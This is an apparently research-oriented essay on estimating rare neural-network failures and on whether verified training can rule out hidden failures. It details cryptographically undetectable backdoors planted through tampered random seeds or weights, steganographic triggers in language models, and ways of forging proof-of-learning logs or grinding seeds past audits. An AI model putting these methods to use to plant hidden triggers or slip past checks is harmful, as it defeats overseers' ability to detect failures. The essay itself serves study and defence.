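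The difficulty returns with the coin flip. An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two must be positive for planted networks and zero for the others. But by the earlier argument, an efficient estimator must give positive answers for almost the same fraction q of both kinds. It is therefore accurate for at most q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 of all networks, plus a negligible amount, so no efficient estimator does more than negligibly better than always answering zero.

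The estimate 2⁻ᵏ/2 has essentially the lowest mean squared error that an efficient method can achieve from T and the weights. It is correct on average, but the planted networks fail with twice that probability and the others never fail. With k = 30, the estimate is about one in two billion. A company running many thousands of these networks could use it to forecast their total number of failures, but not to decide which networks to withdraw. Identifying those networks requires giving the estimator the seed, which contains both the coin flip and x*.

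The Alignment Research Center uses a similar mixture to argue against estimators that model a network's internal activations but allow only activations that some real input could produce. In its version, a function on N inputs is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one, and determining which is computationally hard. The sensible estimate of the failure rate is 1/(2N). An estimator restricted to realizable activations outputs the exact failure rate for some distribution over real inputs, so its output can be positive only if that distribution includes a failing input. Since the estimator generally cannot determine whether one exists, it has to output zero. A good estimator therefore has to be able to represent possibilities that may turn out to be logically inconsistent, much as a person might assign a probability of 1/2 to a distant digit of π being even.

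### Competing with the training process

For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center aims for estimates that are "competitive with the AI system or the training process". This extends the reference-class argument. Since an efficient process selected the weights, a second process that uses a similar amount of compute could follow the selection as it happens. It would start with the estimate for random weights and revise it to account for all the information that training uses to change the weights.

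The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Michael Winer, June 2026) describes the goal as an "epistemically competitive" overseer, meaning that any fact the model learns should also inform the estimator's advice. In Winer's example, a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. If the model's plan to cause harm relied on this fact, the estimated probability of catastrophe should reflect it, even if no human knew the fact. Winer expects that extracting every such fact from the finished weights would be infeasible, because somebody could obfuscate the weights, and proposes recording new structure as training adds it.

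Winer also describes this work as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. Weights that look very unusual as random numbers may be typical of some other distribution, which the advice would describe. In the preimage example, the advice is a single sentence about how T chooses y. Winer writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind for trained networks.

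Being competitive is a lower standard than being accurate. If the author of a dataset planted x* and included only y in the data, T never had access to x*, so a competitive estimator does not have to detect the failure. The centre hopes that deliberate harm is different, because a model that deliberately causes harm has to use information that training put into it. If the model has information that a particular input will appear after release, the estimator has to have that information too.

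The argument that training had the information also doesn't establish how much computation it takes to use that information. When T copies a formula from the data into the weights, T and the estimator both have the whole formula, but neither has its satisfaction probability. The Alignment Research Center therefore needs a further conjecture, stated in its essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour should take no more computation than finding and running the model. The essay calls this plausible but does not prove it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". In the comments on that post, Christiano says that the group is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

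### What does a training process know?

David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that the aim has a clear meaning. People at the centre often describe it as knowing at least as much as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. Matolcsi (2025) reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that he tried for a year to understand this and failed.

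Matolcsi gives the example of the probability that ChatGPT, when given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end with a wish to kill the user. One could measure this probability with enough samples, but training never required computing it, and it is hard to say what it would mean for SGD to "know" it.

A second, clearer reading is that a model that plans to cause harm when it sees a certain signal may have its own estimate of how likely that signal is. One could try to extract that estimate. Matolcsi replies that extracting it is the old problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, since the estimate would appear in one piece of the model's strategic reasoning. Tracking probability distributions through the network would not obviously help find it.

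An early defence in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a search for explanations, run in parallel with SGD, could make the same choices as SGD about what to treat as a bare fact. SGD somehow learns that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a bare fact and that apples fall as a consequence of something more general, without anyone telling it which is which. Matolcsi answers that SGD has to capture only what improves performance, whereas the search would also have to capture scheming reliably, even where scheming doesn't affect performance, without spending effort on countless other irrelevant details.

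The most concrete reply, given in 2026 by a commenter who had returned to the centre, replaces the question of what SGD "knows" with a test. The estimator receives a computing budget m and an explanation, π, roughly as long as the weights. It should then answer typical questions about the network well, just as an estimator with no explanation does for random networks. A question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice. The explanation covers everything that training built into the network, so nobody has to choose which behaviours to explain. It leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator works through with its computing budget.

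The commenter illustrates the standard with a chess program. The estimator should be able to estimate how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning against a given opponent more accurately than one could by playing a set of games.

This gives the aim a workable meaning when the network and its inputs form a self-contained computation, but a less complete one when the inputs come from people. The estimator then has to learn facts about the world from samples, and the commenter acknowledges that someone still has to decide which facts to model. The proposal is to learn everything about the data that helps predict the model's loss, on the grounds that the model can have learned nothing more. The centre has done little work on this so far, and Wu and colleagues list input distributions available only through samples as an open problem, even for their simple networks.

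Matching sampling is also easy when failures are rare, because always answering zero is more accurate than sampling. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and a million samples, the error from answering zero is about thirty times smaller. The Alignment Research Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure to exploit. For rare failures, the value of the guarantee depends on whether that expectation is correct.

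## When the algorithm and data are fixed but the seed is chosen dishonestly

An honest-seed guarantee holds for a fixed training algorithm T and dataset z, and for all but a small share η of uniformly random seeds. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some training algorithms, a supplier who runs T on z as agreed but does not draw the seed at random can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights, the training data and the seed.

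### The honest algorithm

Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. Given an input x with d coordinates, unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The unit's frequency, gᵢ, is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its phase, bᵢ, is uniform between 0 and 1. The dot product gᵢ·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The network's output is the sign of the weighted sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

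Training has two steps:

1. Draw the frequencies and phases at random. They never change afterwards.
2. Compute the features φᵢ(x) for the training examples, and fit the weights w so that the sign of the sum predicts the label.

The second step works with any efficient method for fitting a linear classifier, including methods that make the classifier robust to small malicious changes in its input. Most of the seed determines the frequencies and phases, which anyone can read from the finished network because they are its first-layer weights.

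### Planting and using the key

The attacker changes only the way the frequencies arise:

1. Choose a secret key ω, a vector with few nonzero coordinates.
2. Draw Gaussian frequencies, but only ones for which gᵢ·ω is extremely close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5.
3. Draw the phases and fit w exactly as the honest algorithm does.

Honest frequencies form a round cloud of points. The tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to ω, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are so close together that the cloud looks round to anyone who does not know which direction to check. For inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the key can have length 20 and 100 nonzero coordinates, which puts the layers 0.05 apart in a cloud with standard deviation 1.

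To activate the backdoor on an input x, the attacker adds the key ω to it. This adds gᵢ·ω inside the cosine, which shifts the angle by some number of full turns plus a half turn. A half turn reverses a cosine's sign, so φᵢ(x + ω) ≈ −φᵢ(x). For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, the unit outputs cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If gᵢ·ω = 3.5, adding the key changes the output to cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. All the units reverse together, so the weighted sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite label, even if the attacker does not know w.

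The reversal is not quite exact. If every gᵢ·ω is within β of a half-integer and w has length 1, the new sum differs from the exact opposite of the old one by at most 2πβ√m. The proof therefore assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs, and makes β small enough that the error cannot change the sign. (One of the paper's algorithm listings puts the phase outside the factor of 2π, but the proof uses the formula given here.)

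### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof of undetectability relies on the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. A solver receives many pairs (v, t), where v is a Gaussian vector and t is a number between 0 and 1. The solver has to determine whether every t is uniformly random or every t is the fractional part of v·ω plus a little noise, for some secret ω.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The quantum algorithm of November 2026 works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure, so it does not refute this assumption.

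Goldwasser and colleagues connect the problem to the backdoor by keeping only the pairs with t close to 1/2 and discarding the t values. The remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussians if t was random, and pancakes centred on half-integers if t came from a secret ω. They only sketch this step, which adapts an existing proof for pancakes centred on whole numbers. They then scatter the coordinates of ω among extra Gaussian coordinates, so that the key changes only a small part of the input.

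An efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve the lattice problem. Given vectors of unknown origin, we could use them as frequencies, draw the phases, fit w to the dataset and pass the network to the detector. This procedure is exactly the honest algorithm if the vectors are Gaussian and exactly the attacker's if they are pancakes, so the detector's output would distinguish the two kinds of vectors.

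### What the random bits reveal

A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran T correctly on z. A dishonest supplier can provide this proof, because it did run T correctly on z. The proof rules out the backdoor only if it also establishes where the randomness came from, for example that the client supplied it.

Publishing the seed does not help either, because the frequencies are already visible in the weights and ω was never an input to T. An auditor might ask for the uniform random numbers behind each Gaussian coordinate, but the supplier can compute them after the fact by converting each coordinate to its percentile. These numbers pass every efficient test of randomness, because any test they failed would also detect the pancakes.

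However, a single use of the backdoor can expose it. Anyone who sees both x and x + ω can subtract x to get the key, ω, then use it on any other input. They can also confirm the tampering by checking that every gᵢ·ω is close to a half-integer.

People without the key can also efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides, an observation that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The cosine formula suggests why. In an honest network, the features of two inputs at distance 1 have a correlation of only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so adding a random vector of length 20 should change the label about half the time. The proof does establish that nobody can detect the tampering, which is what matters for an estimator.

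Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor survives further training by gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) does not test this. It verifies only the properties of the key's distribution that the proof needs.

### The random ReLU variant

A second construction uses ReLU units, which output gᵢ·x when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest algorithm draws the gᵢ as Gaussian vectors, averages the units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold fitted to the data. The attacker gives the gᵢ slightly more spread along a secret sparse direction ν. Adding a multiple of ν to an input then raises the average above the threshold, so the backdoor can only change a label from negative to positive.

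Detecting the extra spread is the sparse PCA problem. This problem is hard if, as conjectured, it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this proof shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, which is a weaker guarantee than showing that the advantage is negligible.

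The key's apparent effect here also comes partly from lengthening the input. For inputs of length 1, the average is about 0.40. If the attacker has doubled the variance along ν, adding 2ν to such an input at right angles to ν raises the average to 1.20. The same addition raises it to 0.89 in an honest network.

### What happens to the guarantee

Let G be an efficient estimator that receives the weights, the data and the seed. G's output must exceed any given cutoff about equally often on honest and tampered seeds, as with random and planted strings in the preimage example.

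Suppose the failure probability is below q for nearly all honest seeds and above 4q for the tampered ones. An estimate within a factor of two of the truth is then below 2q for an honest seed and above 2q for a tampered one. If G is this accurate on 99% of honest seeds, it outputs more than 2q on only about 1% of them. The same must hold for tampered seeds, so G is wrong on roughly 99% of them.

The honest-seed guarantee remains true. A uniformly random draw almost never produces a tampered seed, so all the tampered seeds can fall within the share η on which G may fail. The guarantee does not cover a supplier who deliberately chooses a seed from that share.

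If G can sample from D, the failure probabilities can differ only by an amount too small for sampling to reveal, as in the preimage example.

The difference can be far larger if D contains inputs that only the key-holder can make. Suppose the bank's loan classifier from the earlier example uses random Fourier features and correctly classifies about 95% of ordinary applications. If the supplier tampered with the seed, the classifier misclassifies about 95% of them once the supplier adds ω. An estimate from ordinary applications still gives an error rate of about 5%.

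### When the guarantee survives tampering

The argument above requires honest and tampered networks to differ substantially, but only in ways that efficient tests cannot detect. Suppose instead that even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish them with an advantage of at most δ. Whether G is accurate on a network is a yes-or-no property that such a test could check, even if checking it is infeasible in practice. The probability that G is accurate therefore differs by at most δ between honest and tampered seeds, so G is accurate on at least 1 − η − δ of tampered seeds.

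*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves such a bound for a class of deep networks. The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses an input of n integers to m numbers, and training leaves it unchanged. Training can adjust the later layers freely, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The attacker chooses a random vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws a first layer that maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

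The attacker changes only the randomness of the first layer, and δ is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. An efficient test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The total is slightly too small in a tampered network because each row has almost no component along z. I estimate from the standard deviations that this test has an advantage of about 3 percentage points when n = 10,000 and m = 100.

 

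Honest first layers almost always contain vectors like z too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one. An estimator that is reliable on honest networks of this class is therefore nearly as reliable on tampered ones, provided D does not depend on z.

The protection disappears if the attacker makes the outputs agree too closely. In one experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the first layer mapped the planted vector to an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output found by any of three search algorithms was 0.03. In an honest first layer of that size, the shortest output for any vector of +1s and −1s should be about 0.02. If a failure is defined as adding a random vector of +1s and −1s to the input and getting the same first-layer output to nine decimal places, then honest networks almost surely never fail, and tampered ones fail with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

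A test with unlimited computation could tell these networks apart. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no efficient test could, but leave the question open. Their experiments on small matrices indicate that a standard lattice algorithm can recover a planted vector whose output is too close to zero.

### Three facts about a seed

An estimator may know the seed, the supplier may have drawn it honestly, and the estimator may know how the supplier made it. None of these facts implies either of the others. The preimage example shows this if T copies 2k bits of its seed directly into the weights as y, the string that g must output for the network to fail.

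Knowing the seed does not help here, because the estimator can already read y from the weights but still cannot determine whether the supplier planted a failure by setting y = g(x*).

If the supplier drew y uniformly, an estimate of zero is almost certainly right, whether or not the estimator sees the seed.

Even when the supplier chose the seed dishonestly, an estimator can still be accurate if it is told how the seed was made. If it is told that the supplier planted a failure, it can output 2⁻ᵏ, as before, without being given x*. But the supplier's description has to be true, and there is no efficient way to check it from the seed alone.

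Training software typically starts from a short integer, often of 32 or 64 bits, and expands it into all the random numbers the run needs. If the software happened to use g for this, every network in the example would fail on the integer that started its run. An estimate of zero would then be wrong every time, even though nobody had cheated. A guarantee for uniformly random seeds therefore does not automatically apply to seeds from a generator, even a cryptographically secure one.

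### Backdoors in other kinds of training

Later attacks cover more realistic networks, but they alter the network itself rather than just the seed. Someone with T, z and the true seed could rerun the training and see that the weights don't match.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) allows any training procedure, as long as the honest supplier also obfuscates the trained network before releasing it. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the paper proves that a supplier can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights. People who see this backdoor in use still can't use it on new inputs, as they could with the random Fourier features backdoor.

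Their extension to language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, so that a trigger can pass as a normal prompt. The theorem does not cover language models that developers release without obfuscation, and current obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. Eggen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Draguns and others, which uses cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into transformer language models. No efficient method can trigger this backdoor without the key, but it is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

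Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained image classifier. They add Gaussian noise to some weights in its final layers, along with a weak signal in secret sparse directions. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they prove that no efficient test can reliably distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. The proof again rules out only an advantage that does not shrink as the network grows, so a small advantage may remain.

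Eggen and colleagues object that this comparison uses noisy weights that no ordinary training run would produce. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the noisy classifier gives the same label as the original on every input, provided the original's confidence meets a certain condition, so any sound backdoor detector must accept it. That is a good answer for a detector that checks only behaviour. But a process-relative guarantee for T covers neither version, because T produced neither set of weights.

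In the experiments, the attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original classifier's accuracy could notice the drop through ordinary testing, whatever the theorem implies for very large networks.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, and they add no noise. They demonstrate the attack on two standard image architectures, ResNet and Vision Transformer. Detecting it would mean distinguishing two distributions of trained weights that nobody knows how to write down. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice.

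## Checking that the weights came from the stated process

An honest-seed guarantee covers a deployed model only if someone can establish that the program that ran was T, that it ran on the dataset z, that the seed was honest, and that nobody has changed the weights since.

Anyone who holds the weights can check for later changes by comparing a hash of the deployed file with a hash taken when training ended. A customer who can only send queries needs a cryptographic proof that each answer came from those weights. Such proofs exist, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a proof takes over a minute for a single pass through a network with 125 million weights. The other three facts concern the training run and are harder to check.

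### Where the random bits came from

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies for dishonestly chosen seeds like the one used in the random-features backdoor. The client can provide the random bits, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together.

If the client supplies the seed, the dataset must be fixed first. Otherwise the supplier could adapt the data to the seed, which would violate the guarantee's assumption that z does not depend on s. Anyone else who relies on the model also has to trust the client, who could have tampered with the seed.

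For joint generation, Goldwasser and colleagues point to a coin-flipping protocol that Blum published in 1981. In a simple version, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them into the seed. Each bit of the seed is 1 if an odd number of strings have a 1 in that position. One honest server is enough to make the result uniformly random. However, the last server to reveal its string can compute the seed first and then withhold the string. If the others carry on without that string, the server has in effect chosen between two seeds. This can at most double the chance of a seed on which the estimator fails, from η to 2η.

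*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a practical way for a supplier to show that it did not choose the seed freely. The supplier hashes every data point, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. It therefore cannot start from tampered random numbers and work backwards to a dataset that produces them.

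The supplier can still try many seeds. The 32-bit number alone allows about 4.3 billion of them, so if η is one in a million, the estimator fails on about 4,300. Changing one bit of one data point gives another 4.3 billion to try. The guarantee is safe only if η is far below one divided by the number of seeds the supplier could test.

### Outsourced computation and outsourced expertise

Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified training takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone. A more serious limitation, in their view, is that it helps only when the supplier provides nothing but computing power. A client who already knows which algorithm to run on which data can check that the supplier ran it.

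Many clients hire a supplier because they don't know this. If the bank's supplier also designs T, then T could train an ordinary classifier and add the signature backdoor to it. Even a perfect proof that T ran would not rule out the backdoor. The supplier might also choose the data, and no check of this kind detects poisoned data. Someone would have to examine T and z directly, or the estimator would have to work for any trainer and dataset the supplier might submit.

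### Spot-checking a log of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for trainers to show that they did the work of training a model, for example to settle an ownership dispute. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data it used in between. The verifier reruns the stretches of training with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, and accepts them if the resulting weights are within a tolerance of the saved ones.

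The tolerance is necessary because hardware noise accumulates. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from the same initial weights with the same batches, and the new final weights were about 96% as far from the original ones as an independently trained network's weights were. When they reran single steps, the corresponding figure was only 0.1%.

But the tolerance also makes cheating possible. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, constructed false logs that pass verification and take less computation to produce than honest training. They also showed that if the verifier checks only the largest changes, a cheater can control which parts of the log it checks. They conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme robust without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

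Even a robust version of proof-of-learning would not be enough here. It is designed to make forging a log take at least as much compute as honest training, and a supplier who wants to hide a failure may be willing to use that much. The check on the initial weights is also weak, because it only compares the values in each layer with the claimed distribution, so tampered random features would pass.

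Choi and colleagues set a higher standard, aiming to catch any computationally feasible cheat. Their main test relies on short-term memorisation, in which a language model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier checks for this effect at each saved checkpoint, using 1% of the data. The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the method could distinguish honest logs from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

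This test cannot reveal extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining can reveal it if the verifier picks the affected segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small edits to the weights and small additions of data, including additions that insert backdoors. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the trainer doesn't know the data in advance.

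Spot checks are likely to miss rare tampering, just as sampling inputs is likely to miss rare failures. If a trainer tampers with one segment, a verifier who reruns a random 1% of segments has a 1% chance of catching it, and would have to rerun 95% of them for a 95% chance. In a recent scheme, *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a single hash that commits them to all of an epoch's checkpoints, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. This reduces storage but doesn't change the odds of catching tampering.

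### Replaying a run exactly

Exact replay would remove the need for a tolerance, but it is difficult because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. Adding the first two numbers first gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because −65503 rounds to −65504. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and different GPU models add them in different orders. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips.

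*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate in 64-bit precision and round intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most discrepancies. When a result is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer logs the rounding direction and the auditor rounds the same way. The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2. It increased the trainer's time by 20–40% and required logs of roughly 20–100 megabytes per step.

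The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose the rounding direction for each. Twenty such choices allow about a million networks after one step, and the number multiplies with every further step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could not use this freedom to embed an arbitrary backdoor, since every option still uses the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work. For a guarantee that assumes the seed was chosen honestly, these choices are like extra seed bits that the trainer controls.

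Arun and colleagues avoid rounding logs by using a software library called RepOps, which fixes the order of operations on all hardware. In their tests on a single GPU, RepOps made training around 60% slower for a language model with about a billion parameters.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code and regular checkpoints, so anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and check that every bit matches. The reproducible software was about five times slower than an optimised version of standard tools on the same 48 GPUs.

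If all 80,957 steps replay correctly from the seeded initial weights, the final weights are exactly T(s, z). Replaying them all on one ordinary machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many auditors. This works only if each step is checked by an honest auditor. The seed, 42, was not drawn at random, so an honest-seed guarantee does not strictly apply. But 42 is a conventional choice, so it seems unlikely that anyone searched for a bad seed.

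A matching replay also doesn't show that the code was right. While developing the model, Donaghy and colleagues found that a faulty attention routine was giving zero gradients for one part of the calculation, a fault that an exact replay would have reproduced.

Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, requires no change to the trainer's software. It imitates a GPU's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used. In tests on three generations of NVIDIA chips, its results matched the chips' results bit for bit. A full replay of a training run would also have to reproduce the order of the data and the way different machines combined their results.

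Exact replay also lets a referee settle disputes without rerunning the whole training process. In Arun and colleagues' scheme, a client gives the same job to two or more suppliers. If their results differ, the referee compares hashes to find the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and reruns only that operation. The client gets the correct result if at least one supplier is honest, but has to pay for the training at least twice. If all the suppliers cheat in the same way, their results match and the scheme doesn't detect the cheating.

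### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check the weights without seeing the data or rerunning anything. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, then proves that the algorithm produces those weights from that data. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for models built from decision trees. It requires that an honest trainer can produce a valid proof, that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the data or model.

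If T is randomised, a proof that doesn't cover how the seed was chosen shows only that some seed produces these weights. For the toy trainer that outputs its seed as the weights, such a seed exists for every θ.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier systems: Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit, Kaizen and one by Garg and others.

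| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving as many training steps as Donaghy and colleagues ran would take more than two years. Their model is also about 160 times larger than the one Kaizen handled, and each Kaizen step covers only 16 images.

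Liang and colleagues can handle larger models because their proof does not cover training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Adding up timings for the main operations gives 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights first prevents the trainer from changing them after seeing the test texts, but the proof establishes nothing about T, s or z. For estimating rare failures, the method is a certified form of sampling and needs as many samples as ordinary sampling.

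### Checking your own run and someone else's

A developer checking its own run can avoid most of these difficulties. It can draw the seed itself, keep a complete log and repeat steps on the same hardware, and it doesn't need to hide anything from the verifier. When engineering problems interrupted their run, for example, Donaghy and colleagues restarted from saved checkpoints and compared the hashes of repeated steps with the originals. The remaining danger is that an employee or intruder could alter the data, the code or the finished weights, so the developer has to keep its records where the people running the training can't change them.

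The whole record may also be false. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer can claim to have started from the final weights. The trainer therefore has to commit to the data and the source of the seed before training starts. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), it is unworkable to check a training process by rerunning all of it. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

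Outsiders also need access to secrets. Srivastava and colleagues' method works only with auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights, and Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. ZKAudit avoids the need to share secrets. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and auditors can then request the result of any function they choose. In principle, that function could be the estimator G, so an outsider could get a verified estimate of p(θ) without seeing the weights. The proofs currently require too much computation for this to be practical for large models.

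## Whether ordinary training can produce networks that hide failures

If a developer has proved that it ran T on the dataset z with an honest seed, how much this helps an estimator depends on which kinds of networks T can produce. In the preimage example and the backdoors, a person put something into the weights that made the failure hard to find. It is less clear whether ordinary training by gradient descent could do the same without a person's intervention.

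### Gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner

Knowing only that T is gradient descent rules out very little. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent can match any efficient learning algorithm if we can choose the network and its initial weights.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm sees polynomially many labelled examples of an unknown function and then predicts the labels of new inputs with some accuracy. Abbe and Sandon show how to build a polynomial-size network on which gradient descent, using one example per step, reaches almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The gap in accuracy shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. A polynomial-time program computes the initial weights, which are not random and may depend on the learning problem but not on the particular function that generates the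 labels.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, extended the result to batches of b examples. Take any learner that uses m examples with n-bit inputs, and suppose the computer rounds each coordinate of the gradient to a multiple of ρ. The conditions are as follows:

- The rounding must be fine enough, with ρ below both 1/(8b) and 1/12. For batches of 1,000, ρ must be below 1/8,000, which takes 13 binary digits.
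- Training takes a number of steps proportional to mn/δ, each with a fresh batch.
- The network's size is polynomial in the learner's running time, n, m, b, 1/ρ, 1/δ and the number of random bits the learner uses. Its units use a special activation function made of five straight pieces.

The trained network's expected squared error is then at most δ above the learner's, whatever the data distribution.

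The proof uses gradients to read the data. Let Φ(x) be 1 if x has some property and 0 otherwise, and consider the model f(x) = 1 − wΦ(x) with w = 0. This model predicts 1 for every input, so it is wrong only on examples labelled 0. One gradient step of size 1 changes w to the fraction of the batch that is labelled 0 and has the property. With fine enough rounding this fraction is exact, and repeating the process with different properties can copy individual examples into the weights bit by bit. The rest of the network is a circuit that runs the learner on those examples.

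The learner could be a contrived one that reads a string y from the labels and returns the preimage network for that y. Gradient descent on a suitable network would then behave like the toy trainer that copies its dataset into the weights. The theorem compares only average errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will reproduce a failure on one input in 2ᵏ. But except with probability at most δ, the construction recovers real training examples and carries out the learner's computation on them, including any rare failures.

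We can also get arbitrary weights from gradient descent more simply by starting from a network that already has the failure and adding the layer that Goldwasser and colleagues use to stop further training from changing it. A guarantee for "all networks trained by gradient descent", with the architecture and initial weights left open, is therefore no easier to achieve than one for every efficient trainer. If a single estimator sees only the weights, this guarantee is the same as the worst-case one.

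Abbe, Kamath and colleagues do not think their result explains modern deep learning, because the result depends on "an extremely particular initialization" unlike those used in practice. They also cite work by Malach and others showing that even a mild restriction, such as requiring the untrained network's output to be close to zero, can significantly change what gradient descent can learn. A useful guarantee would therefore need to specify the architecture and the distribution of initial weights.

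### What gradient descent fails to learn

The standard hard case is a parity function, which labels an input by whether a secret subset of its n bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Linear algebra recovers the subset from slightly more than n random examples. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports an experiment with a one-hidden-layer network large enough to represent any parity function. With about 30 input bits, training did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

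Abbe and Sandon proved a limit of this kind for gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs and adds a little random noise to each step. For large enough n, no polynomial-size network learns a random parity with accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. The result holds for every choice of initial weights, as long as the noise has variance at least 2^(−n/10) and neither the step size nor the gradients exceed 2^(n/10). For n = 300, 2^(n/10) is about a billion.

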